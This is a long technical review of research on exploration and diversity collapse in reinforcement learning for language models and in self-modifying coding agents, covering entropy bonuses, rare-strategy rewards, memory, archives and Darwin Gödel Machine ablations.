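Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on easy and hard mathematics problems with entropy bonuses of different strengths. A stronger bonus improved accuracy on the hard set and reduced it on the easy one. At a bonus coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and the responses became much longer. In an experiment by Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), reported in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, plain GRPO lost its entropy, while GRPO with a direct bonus became unstable because entropy grew uncontrollably.

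The size of the vocabulary may explain why the bonus overshoots. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and training moves 5% of the probability evenly onto 100,000 other tokens, nearly all of them nonsense in that position. The entropy rises from 0 to 0.77 nats, while an even choice between two sensible tokens would give only 0.69, so a bonus on token entropy rewards the nonsense more.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with an adaptive one. Their method measures the model's entropy at the start of training and sets a target at some fraction of that value. It then raises the coefficient when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. The bonus applies only to questions that the model often gets wrong.

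They report two kinds of accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@32. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@32 of over 99.9%. The table gives average percentages over four mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 base models of two sizes. Clip-Cov is one of Cui and colleagues' methods for limiting updates.

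| Training | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@32 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 61.5 | 33.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO | 43.9 | 64.0 | 46.0 | 66.0 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.1 | 70.6 | 55.0 | 75.2 |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 51.1 | 72.5 | 55.4 | 76.0 |

Plain GRPO raised the larger model's pass@1 by 13 points but left its pass@32 slightly lower than before. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without extending the range of problems it could solve. The adaptive bonus improved both measures, so one can rise without the other falling. But Clip-Cov, which has no bonus, came within two points of it throughout the table, so the results are better evidence for controlling entropy than for using a bonus to do it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, likewise finds strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

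Chen and colleagues instead vary the limits on how far one update can change a token's probability. Their schedules let entropy rise and then fall, or oscillate within a shrinking band. They too report less collapse and better benchmark scores than methods with static limits.

### Three regimes

These experiments find workable settings by trial and error. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how strong exploration has to be to prevent collapse in a simplified setting. They studied test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model has no answer key. The model samples several answers to a problem, and training rewards those that agree with the others. This reinforces whatever the model already prefers, so the model collapses easily.

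Their simplest version has one problem with n possible answers. The reward for answer i is its own probability pᵢ, the chance that another sample agrees with it. Exploration pulls every probability toward 1/n with strength c. Under one standard form of gradient training, the probabilities change at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

The sum is the average reward, so the reward makes an answer more common if its frequency is above that average, while exploration pushes its frequency back toward 1/n.

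Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. Reward and exploration then cancel when

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

If c is larger than the right-hand side, the leader loses ground. If it is smaller, the leader gains. Near M = 1/n, where the leader has almost no lead, the right-hand side is 1/n. It peaks at M = 1/2, where it equals n/(4(n−1)). These two values divide the range of c into three regimes. With ten answers, they are 0.10 and 0.28:

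- **Below 0.10**, even a tiny lead grows. At c = 0.05, the leading answer ends up with about 95% of the probability.
- **Above 0.28**, every policy spreads out until each answer has 10%.
- **Between them**, the starting point decides. At c = 0.20, the curve crosses at about 24% and 76%. A leading answer that starts at 20% falls back to 10%, while one that starts at 30% grows until it settles near 76%.

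Preventing collapse therefore takes the smallest coefficient early in training. A coefficient just above 0.10 is enough while the policy is nearly uniform, but once the leading strategy has half the probability, only a coefficient above 0.28 will displace it. A coefficient that would have prevented the collapse may be too small to reverse it.

In the middle regime, the policy either commits to one answer or becomes uniform, so preventing collapse this way erases all the model's information about which answer was likelier. Smoothing toward the uniform policy can't concentrate probability on two or three good candidates.

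An entropy bonus pulls toward the uniform policy slightly differently, but Hwang and Hwang find a similar window of coefficients in which the outcome depends on the starting point. The lower boundary is again 1/n, and for ten answers their formula puts the upper one at about 0.22. With 256 answers, the window runs from 0.004 to 0.117, a thirtyfold range. This may partly explain why a coefficient tuned on one model or dataset fails on another, although most of those experiments based rewards on an answer key rather than agreement. With fixed rewards, the exp(rᵢ/γ) formula has only one solution, so there is no such window.

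The boundaries also depend on the reward. When training rewards only the most frequent answer in a group of 16, the smoothing boundaries for ten answers become 0.36 and 0.77. Raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes only the speed of the collapse and doesn't create a boundary. In one of Hwang and Hwang's simulations, doubling the temperature cut the time to collapse from 950 steps to 100.

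### A bonus for rare answers

A more targeted exploration method gives a larger bonus to answers that fewer samples in the group share. If N of the G samples give the same answer, each receives a bonus of −c log(N/G), plus a reward of 1 if that answer is the most frequent.

Consider a group of eight in which seven samples agree and one differs. Each of the seven receives 1 + 0.13c, and the odd one receives 2.08c. The odd answer comes out ahead only if 1.95c is greater than 1, so c has to exceed 0.51. For a group of G, the same calculation gives

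$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

Below this threshold, the leading answer replaces all the others once it is close to dominating. Larger groups need a smaller coefficient, 0.24 for a group of 64, because a single answer that differs from the rest makes up a smaller share of the group and so receives a larger bonus.

The threshold rises if the programmer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. In the group of eight, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.33, so the division widens the gap between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 to about 3. A bonus inside the reward is divided by the same number, so the comparison doesn't change. A bonus added afterwards has to overcome a gap of about 3 instead of 1, which takes a coefficient of 1.55. A policy that is still spread out needs 1.38 for free-form answers. Across the group sizes that Hwang and Hwang computed, keeping a spread-out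 policy from collapsing takes a coefficient roughly two to three times as large when the bonus is added after the division as when it is inside the reward.

An ordinary entropy term in GRPO's loss bypasses the division by the standard deviation in the same way. As a policy trained on agreement concentrates, the standard deviation shrinks and the reward term grows, so a fixed bonus weakens relative to the reward term as the policy nears collapse.

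The predictions did well in a test on multiple-choice questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Hwang and Hwang tried groups of 8 to 64 samples and added the bonus either before or after the division. When runs started from a spread-out policy, all of them collapsed with the coefficient at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none collapsed at about 1.2 times.

### More correct answers, lower accuracy

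In the next experiment, a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, wrote full solutions to 128 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. By design, the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Training used groups of eight and ran for 200 steps.

Without exploration, between 66% and 79% of the tracked problems collapsed onto one answer. With a coefficient of 0.6 and the bonus applied before the division, at most 2% collapsed in each of the six runs. With the same coefficient applied after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed. Runs with other coefficients placed one threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 and the other between 1.2 and 1.8, consistent with the predicted values of 0.51 and 1.38.

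| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | – | 0.603 |
| Trained without a bonus | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| Trained with the bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

With the bonus, the samples were much more likely to include a correct answer, but single answers were right much less often, and pass@1 was hardly better than before training. Preserving alternatives helps only if something can pick out the right one. When a separate model graded the solutions and chose one, the bonus's 15-point lead in pass@32 shrank to a 4-point lead in the accuracy of the chosen answer. The same grader did best with samples from the untrained model, so on these problems the bonus mostly limited the damage from training on agreement.

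### A wrong majority stays in front

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35%. More exploration can bring these figures closer together, but Hwang and Hwang prove that it can't make the right answer more common than the wrong one if training treats all answers alike.

The proof uses a symmetry. If the training rule has no information about which answer is which, swapping the labels of two answers in one valid course of training gives another valid course. For the right answer to overtake the wrong one, their probabilities would have to be equal at some moment. The original and swapped courses would coincide at that moment, and because the rule allows only one continuation from any point, the probabilities would stay equal from then on. The same argument applied backward in time implies that they were always equal, which contradicts the 40/35 start.

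The result holds for smooth average training on one problem. Sampling noise and weights shared across problems can both reorder answers. In the multiple-choice test, the leading letter switched on some questions where the answers had collapsed. Such switches are accidental and don't tend to favour correct answers. Systematic correction needs a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a test suite.

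### Varied tokens, one strategy

So far, "variety" has meant variety of tokens or of final answers. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats token entropy as a direct proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths. This proxy can fail badly, as a small example shows.

An entropy bonus can reward an agent with one strategy more than an agent with two. Suppose two coding agents each write 100 tokens per solution. The first always rewrites the whole file, but at ten points it picks between two phrasings with equal probability. Each of these choices has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the agent's average token entropy is 10 × 0.69/100, or 0.069. The second agent picks with equal probability at the start between rewriting the file and editing single lines, then writes one fixed text for each. Its average is 0.0069, so its bonus is a tenth of the first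 agent's.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, make the same point with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions may both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how many steps they write out. Factoring into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different approach, but comparing tokens doesn't show that this solution differs more from the other two than they do from each other.

Counting final answers doesn't solve this. Cao and colleagues compute a "semantic entropy" by grouping responses that reach the same result, which works well as a sign of the model's uncertainty. But factoring and the quadratic formula both give 2 and 3, so they are grouped together, and a bonus for rare answers wouldn't distinguish them either. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out that tokens used in planning tend to have higher entropy than tokens that carry out a plan, and some methods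 act only at such high-entropy positions. That probably ties the bonus more closely to the choice of approach, but the measure is still indirect.

### Rewarding rare strategies

Hu and colleagues measure strategies directly. Their method, uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, samples eight solutions to each problem and asks a larger language model to group them by approach, ignoring differences in notation and wording. It then multiplies each solution's GRPO advantage by

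$$w = \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

where f is the number of solutions in the same group and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose six solutions use the formula correctly, one factors correctly, and one guesses wrong. Plain GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of 0.38, so the formula receives six times as much total reinforcement as factoring. With α = 1, each formula solution gets 0.063 and the factoring solution keeps 0.38, so the two approaches receive equal totals. This is fitness sharing applied to a training signal, and Hu and colleagues relate their method to novelty search and quality-diversity.

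The paper summarises performance by the average height of the pass@k curve. For Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with k up to 64, this was 0.131 before reinforcement learning, 0.116 after ordinary GRPO and 0.160 after uniqueness-aware training. The paper also reports that the model covered more of the solution strategies identified by human annotators, which is more direct evidence of variety than pass@k. Other gains were smaller. On a harder set of mathematics questions, with k up to 256, the method scored 0.291, the same as the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO scored 0.273. With Qwen3-8B, the method beat the better of two token-level methods by 0.012 on those questions and by 0.004 on physics problems.

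The rule has a weakness where stepping stones matter, because the weight also multiplies negative advantages. In the example above, a failed solution that is alone in its group takes the full penalty of −2.65, while a failed solution that used the formula would be one of seven and take a seventh of that. Rare strategies therefore face the heaviest penalties until they start to work, and only then does the weight protect them. The method also has no archive, so it keeps no copy of a strategy that training drives out.

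### What carries over to agents that rewrite code

These results also matter for agents that don't change the model's weights, because the model's developer has usually trained it with reinforcement learning before the loop begins. If that training narrowed the model to a few approaches, it will suggest few kinds of edit when the agent uses it as a mutation operator.

A loop that tests many edits and keeps the best depends more on pass@k than on pass@1. A base model tuned for single-answer accuracy may therefore be a worse source of edits than its benchmark scores suggest, if the loop's tests can recognise a good edit. The MATH-500 grader shows how much of the advantage of a high pass@k an imperfect judge can lose. Pass@1 matters more when an agent must get a long series of steps right without checking them.

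The specific thresholds don't transfer to self-improving agents. Hwang and Hwang's theory describes a single problem that has a fixed list of possible answers, and the training runs discussed here mostly used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind current agents. The equations also don't account for how an edit to an agent's code changes which edits it can make next.

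The symmetry argument generalizes better because it doesn't depend on model size. An agent that accepts edits because most of its own samples agree on them has no systematic way to overturn a bad favourite, however much it explores, whereas a benchmark or test suite gives it one. The advantage of acting early is more speculative. If an agent's memory or training reinforces whatever it did before, protecting alternatives in the first rounds should be easier than restoring them after one strategy dominates. Researchers could check this by adding the same protection to self-modifying agents at different points in a run.

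## Experiments that isolate where the narrowing comes from

Several experiments from 2026 switch off or change selection, memory or the model that writes the edits, one at a time, to separate their effects.

### Mutation without selection

Gurkan and colleagues removed selection. They had a language model produce one mutated version of a small program, then mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, whatever it did. The model saw only the current program, so it had no memory of earlier steps.

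The programs steer an agent around a grid with commands such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward". The researchers also reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the arrangement of conditions and loops but leaves out the particular actions, directions and sensors. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" gives a new program with the same skeleton.

A classical mutation operator served as the comparison. It picks a random point in the program and replaces everything below it with random code. Its chains averaged about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, worked from three starting programs with 50 differently worded instructions. Its median chain visited about 10 skeletons, and 87% of its chains visited fewer than 20.

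The wording made a large and unpredictable difference. The table gives averages over 30 chains for each of four instructions.

| Instruction asked for | Different programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| a program "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Part of the gap in skeletons probably arises because the model was asked for a small mutation, which is a good reason to leave the structure alone, while the classical operator often replaces a large piece of the program. But this doesn't explain why the model kept returning to the same programs. The starting program for these chains contains five sensor queries, each of which can take 12 forms, so almost 250,000 programs share its skeleton even if the actions stay the same. Small random steps in a space that size would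 rarely repeat a program, yet the model found only 52 programs in 300 steps. In one chain that the researchers mapped, it spent most of its steps alternating between two programs.

Variety differed between models at least as much as between instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more than the classical average. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. The researchers ran only one chain for each pairing of model and instruction, so the ranking is rough. All seven models are also well behind the current frontier.

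The programming language is also a toy, and a skeleton describes only a program's structure, so two programs with the same skeleton can steer an agent in opposite directions. The experiment establishes that a search can narrow without selection, but because of these limits it doesn't prove that the model ran out of strategies.

*ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) tested whether asking a model for bigger changes produces them, using programs that trade futures. Each parent and child ran on the same market data, and the distance between them was measured by how often their trading signals differed. When the prompt only asked for a low, medium or high degree of change, the request had almost no correlation with this distance (0.018). Training the model on examples labelled with measured distances raised the correlation to 0.310, and further training that favoured children whose behaviour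 matched the request raised it to 0.824.

That last step also made the search faster, but the average score on later market data didn't improve (0.448, compared with 0.481 without it). A large change in behaviour isn't necessarily a new strategy, since reversing one comparison in a trading rule can alter nearly every trade. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such requests better.

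### What memory adds

The maze experiment by Li and colleagues compared two agents that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and had 20 attempts of ten moves each. One used Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a short reflection after each attempt and reads it before the next. It never found the cell worth 80. The other agent started fresh on every attempt and sometimes reached that cell. Neither agent had a population or changed its weights, so the reflections are the likely cause of the difference.

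The Reflexion agent still had the higher average. In most of the three text-adventure games, it also had a higher average than the memoryless agent but a lower maximum. A loop that keeps the best of many edits would gain more from a higher maximum than from a higher average, just as it would from a higher pass@k than from a higher pass@1.

An agent can narrow this way even if it records its results accurately. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a data agent that tried rebalancing and correctly recorded that performance dropped. It then concluded that rebalancing was generally ineffective. With that conclusion in memory, the agent didn't test other settings that might have helped.

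*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* tests the effect of accumulated history more directly. The researchers took coding agents that had plateaued on a programming-contest problem and continued the search in two ways. In one, the same agents kept their sessions and the record of all their candidates. In the other, new agents started with only the best candidate. The table shows the average improvement after 30 more proposals per agent.

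| Setup | Kept history | Kept only the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents that see each other's candidates | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Runs with forgetting also cost a little over half as much as runs without it, because an agent in a long session has to process the whole history at every step. The researchers ran each comparison only three times, and results varied widely (the 9.2% has a standard deviation of 6.9 points), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the agents' behaviour also suggests that forgetting helps. As sessions grew, edits shrank from around 100 lines to a few in the single-agent runs, and reasoning fell to a third or less. In the teams, forgetting reversed both trends.

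Forgetting deletes every stored alternative, which is the opposite of what an archive does. If these agents had stalled mainly because they lacked old candidates to return to, deleting the remaining ones should have made the stall worse. Their own history was apparently the bigger obstacle. The test removed the session and the candidate record together, so it doesn't show which one hindered the agents. Larger edits may also still belong to the same strategy.

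### A map of untried options

Li and colleagues kept the memory but changed what it records. Their system, APEX, builds a strategy map, which is a network of milestones such as "collect the brass lantern", with links showing which milestones must come before others. For each milestone, the map stores how often the agent has tried it, the average reward and how much the reward varied. A milestone also gets credit for rewards it later makes possible, even if it earns none itself.

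When the agent has to choose its next milestone, it tries any available one that it hasn't tried before. Otherwise it draws a random score for each milestone v and picks the highest:

$$\text{score}(v) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\bar r_v,\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}_v}{n_v}\right)$$

Here r̄ᵥ is the average reward, Varᵥ is its variance and nᵥ is the number of tries. Under this rule, the agent abandons a weak milestone only after there is good evidence that it's weak. Suppose one milestone averages 40 after 20 tries, with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 30 after four tries, with a standard deviation of 40. The agent picks the second about 31% of the time. If the second milestone still has the same average and standard deviation after 100 tries, the agent picks it less than 1% of the time.

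New milestones come from a step called Fork Discovery. Every five attempts, a language model reads summaries of recent play, looks for things the agent noticed but never tried, and adds as many as six of them to the map.

APEX scored highest on all nine text games in the study. The table shows the average score over the last five of 50 attempts. The "best other" column gives the highest score among three other methods that learn from past attempts.

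| Game | No memory | Reflexion | Best other | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 39.8 | 59.8 | 46.0 | 73.0 |
| Balances | 11.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Zork3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Temple | 6.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 20.8 |
| Pentari | 6.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 46.0 |
| Ludicorp | 13.6 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| Deephome | 17.2 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 103.4 |
| Detective | 70.0 | 144.0 | 314.0 | 322.0 |
| Ztuu | 0.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

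On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic websites, APEX scored 55.9. The best alternative, an agent that kept transcripts of earlier attempts, scored 50.5, and the agent without memory scored 42.3. APEX cost about as much to run as the other learning methods. The last five attempts at a game aren't independent, so small gaps such as 322 against 314 are weak evidence of a real difference.

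One ablation removed Fork Discovery but kept the map and the rule for spreading the agent's attempts, so the map contained only milestones the agent had already reached. The score fell from 73 to 65 on Zork1, from 46 to 24 on Pentari and from 29 to 5 on Ztuu, where it was no better than Reflexion's. On Pentari, Fork Discovery had added "open chest", which the agent had come across but never deliberately tried, and the average score then rose from 28 to 43.

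Fork Discovery can only find options that left some trace in earlier attempts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that APEX can't discover strategies entirely outside the agent's past knowledge.

### Different candidates, one idea

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, looked for narrowing at the level of strategy in loops that improve molecules, sets of network nodes and GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). They distinguish a candidate, such as one kernel, from a principle, the design idea behind a family of candidates. One kernel principle is to pad the inputs and multiply them in a single batch. Another is to split the work into parallel blocks and merge the partial results. Dozens of kernels that differ only in block size share one principle.

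They counted principles with a measure based on entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_p \pi_p \ln \pi_p\Big)$$

where πₚ is the share of the best candidates that use principle p. If 49 of the 50 best candidates share one principle and the last uses another, this effective number is 1.1, not 2. In practice they estimated principles from proxies, such as a molecule's core structure or a language model's labels for kernels.

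A run counted as a strong case of collapse if its effective number was low, it stalled with at least 30% of its budget left, and its result was much worse than a known solution. Of 161 runs, 55% met all three conditions and another 23% gave partial evidence. The exact percentages depend on the cutoffs, which the researchers chose separately for each task.

The kernel runs show that code can vary even when it nearly all uses the same approach. Among the ten fastest kernels in a run, the effective number of approaches ended between 1.03 and 1.14 on average, depending on the model, yet the text of the code stayed fairly varied for three of the four models. In 64 of 80 runs, the search ended with at most two effective approaches and a kernel that took at least twice as long as an expert's.

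Two controls guard against treating every case of narrowing as harmful. On a network small enough for the researchers to check every possible answer, the loops narrowed but finished close to the best answer. On an easier kernel task, all 25 runs of one optimizer beat the expert by at least a factor of two. None of these runs counted as collapse.

For the other kernels, Ran and colleagues recorded when each approach first appeared. Approaches that started slower than the best existing kernel usually got only a few further attempts. This looks like the loss of stepping stones, though it is a correlation. The expert's approach appeared after a run's first approach in only 18 cases across 80 runs, 16 of them with Claude Sonnet 5. It usually started slower than the best existing kernel, but in 11 of the 18 cases it produced the run's fastest kernel. This count excludes runs that began with the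 expert's approach. Unless there were many of those, most runs never produced an example of it for an archive to protect.

On the molecule task, the researchers then told the model the idea it was missing, a design principle behind the best known solutions, without showing it any of those molecules. The table gives the average best score over five runs, on a scale where the best known molecule scores 4.70.

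| Model | No hint | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 4.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.09 | 4.02 |

For the first two models, the missing idea was evidently most of the problem. GPT-5.4 gained less, and Qwen gained nothing. On the kernel tasks, naming the expert's approach from the start improved 14 of 46 runs and made 21 worse. A general warning about settling too early, with advice to try something fundamentally different, improved 28 of 48 runs and made 12 worse. A model may be unable to implement a good idea well enough to compete with a mediocre one it has already refined.

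Common ways of adding randomness helped only a little. Without them, the best molecule's score averaged 4.03. Proposals that ignored existing candidates raised this to 4.05, and web search raised it to 4.11. A higher sampling temperature gave 4.09 on the three models that allowed it. These loops could explore from the beginning, so the small gains can't be explained by adding randomness too late.

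### Mixing models and starting plans

Another way to vary the proposals is to use several models. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) draws each mutation from a pool of models by different companies and screens out near-duplicates. If a new program is very similar to one in the archive, another model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This kind of filter can't create alternatives. If 93% of a model's proposals repeated a known structure, a filter on structure would need about 14 proposals for each one it kept.

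In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested a mixture of models more directly. Their task was Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. They used MAP-Elites with one axis for a program's length multiplied by its survival time and another for the share of memory it touched. One setup ran a single search with about 250 model calls per round. The others split the same budget among four searches that exchanged their best programs, and used either four copies of one model or four different models. The table shows results for the final archives, with the four archives in each split setup merged into one. The QD-Score is the sum of the scores of all stored programs.

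| Setup | Cells filled | QD-Score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, four models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the search among copies of one model didn't fill more cells, so the extra coverage came from using different models. The QD-Score result is less certain because the paper contradicts itself, with a figure caption that lists the same-model setup as scoring highest. The single-model rows also appear to be averages over the four models. If so, the mixture may have beaten the average model but not the best one.

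The final programs also fought human-written programs. The search that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the four models, beat or tied 85.0% of them as part of the mixture and 82.5% alongside copies of itself, a difference well within the variation between runs. The weaker models gained more, but they also received programs from stronger ones. Donaghy and Rastogi provide decent evidence that mixing models broadens an archive in this game, but much weaker evidence that it improves the best result.

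Ran and colleagues also tried a mixture of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their molecule task. The 50 best molecules still had an effective number of only 1.3 core structures, and the average best score was 4.17, compared with 4.19 for GPT-4o alone. Their optimizer had no archive that protected different core structures, whereas Core War's grid kept the best program in every cell. The tasks and models also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a search needs both a varied source of candidates and some way to protect the candidates it produces.

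Variety can also come from the starting point. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Self-Evolution for Algorithmic Code Optimization*, ask the model for several distinct plans before it writes any code, such as a greedy algorithm, dynamic programming and bit manipulation. The search then mutates and combines the resulting programs. With a budget of 30 programs per problem, removing the planning step lowered a score for the code's time and memory efficiency from 68.1% to 63.8%. Removing the system's memory of past successes and failures lowered it to 63.1%, so memory doesn't always hurt. This memory included explicit records of what to avoid, and the system used it alongside a population of programs.

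The full system also kept improving for longer, averaging 0.29 improvements in the last ten rounds, compared with 0.06 for an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The ablation didn't measure how many strategies survived, so better starting programs may explain part of the gain. All the plans also come from one model, so they are limited to approaches that model can generate.

### Why an archive can't supply variety

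Suppose a coding agent could use a strategy C that beats everything in its archive. One model proposes C once in 10,000 edits, and another proposes it once in 100. The archive never loses C after finding it. In 300 edits, a search with the first model has a 3% chance of finding C, and a search with the second has a 95% chance. Splitting the edits evenly between them gives a 78% chance, which makes it a safer choice if nobody knows in advance which model is better. If both models propose C only once in 10,000 edits, mixing them leaves the chance at 3%.

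The archive is not in this calculation because it can act only after a model has proposed C. Niching, MAP-Elites and novelty search all have this limit. Ran and colleagues similarly argue that quality-diversity archives protect only the niches that a search has already reached.

An archive can still influence what the model proposes, because the model edits whichever parent it receives. An unusual parent might lead to C more often than a typical one would, which is how stepping stones are supposed to work. But in the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, changing the starting program had only a modest effect, while changing the wording of the instruction or the model had a large one. A varied set of parents may therefore help a language model less than it helped the random operators in older work.

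Gurkan and colleagues suggest running mutation chains without selection before a search begins, to find prompts that keep producing new structures. For a self-modifying agent, one test at the start isn't enough. If the agent can rewrite the prompt that requests its edits, it might replace "exploratory modifications" with "a small mutation" because careful edits break fewer things. In the toy language, that change in wording reduced the average number of structures from 140 to fewer than two.

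## Ablation studies: self-modifying agents with and without an archive

An archive may help a self-modifying agent undo bad edits and build on versions that looked weak at first, though it can't supply a strategy that the model never proposes. When researchers removed the archive from two systems that edit their own code and ran them again, progress nearly stopped. Much of that loss probably occurred because the agents could no longer go back after a bad edit. The evidence that it helps to build on weaker versions is more limited.

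### How the Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical agent that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change helps. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a benchmark test. It starts from one simple coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each of 80 iterations, a separate model reads a parent agent's log from a failed task and suggests an improvement, which the parent then makes. The new agent joins the archive permanently if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

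Zhang and colleagues give each agent in the archive a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here αᵢ is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive.

The part that depends on the score rises steeply, from 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks to 0.50 for one that solves half. The part that depends on children falls as an agent gains working children. An agent with a score of 0.5 and nine working children has a weight of 0.05, while an agent with a score of 0.3 and no children has a weight of 0.12, so the search is more than twice as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent.

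The second part, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, depends only on how many children an agent has, not on how much it differs from other agents. Suppose an agent with strategy A scores 0.5 and has ten children that are near-copies of it, each with the same score and no children yet. Each copy has a weight of 0.5. A single agent with strategy B and a score of 0.3 has a weight of 0.12, about 2% of the total. Fitness sharing would discount the ten copies because they resemble one another. MAP-Elites, with strategy as the descriptor, would keep only the best A agent and pick the B agent half the time.

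The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore not a quality-diversity method like MAP-Elites. Its archive always keeps B available, and counting each agent's children steers the search toward agents it has rarely tried. But the search still picks most parents from whichever strategy has the most high-scoring agents.

### The ablations

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, which involve fixing real issues in open-source Python projects, and 14.0% of the tasks in Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages.

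| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive always modifies its newest working agent, even if that agent scores worse than its parent. Ordinary hill climbing would reject such an edit. Without that check, later edits build on bad ones, and on Polyglot the agent ended no better than it began. Removing the archive eliminated both the alternative agents and the ability to return to an earlier one. A single backup of the best version would restore that ability without preserving any diversity.

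The ablation that always picks the best-scoring agent as the parent is a better test of diversity. It can recover from a bad edit, because the next edit starts from the best agent, but it never builds on a weaker one. It scored 10.3 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot.

Lost strategies may not fully explain even this gap. One lucky benchmark score can keep a mediocre agent as the parent for many iterations. Some of the archive's benefit may also come from allowing repeated attempts at the same idea. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents can build a finer-grained editing tool in many ways, with very different results, and that the archive lets the search try several of them. Under the definition used here, these are variations on one strategy. The ablations compare scores and don't measure how many strategies survived.

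The task samples were small. Every new SWE-bench agent first attempted 10 tasks, and those that could edit code attempted another 50. Agents that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the top two attempted 200 in total. On Polyglot, agents that solved more than 40% of the first 10 tasks moved on to a set of 50, so the 8-point gap amounts to four tasks. The paper reports repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

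Each version had 80 iterations, but the full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the version without an archive and the one in which the starting agent makes every edit cost about $10,000 each. The full system probably cost more partly because more of its agents passed the initial test and went on to longer ones. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two versions.

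A later comparison in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller advantage over picking the best parent. It tested the Darwin Gödel Machine against SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that always builds on its best version. Both started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 task attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 53.3% on SWE-bench and SICA scored 50.0%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, they scored 27.1% and 25.4%, a difference of one task. SICA reached its SWE-bench score using only 45% of its budget, after which it ran into repeated errors.

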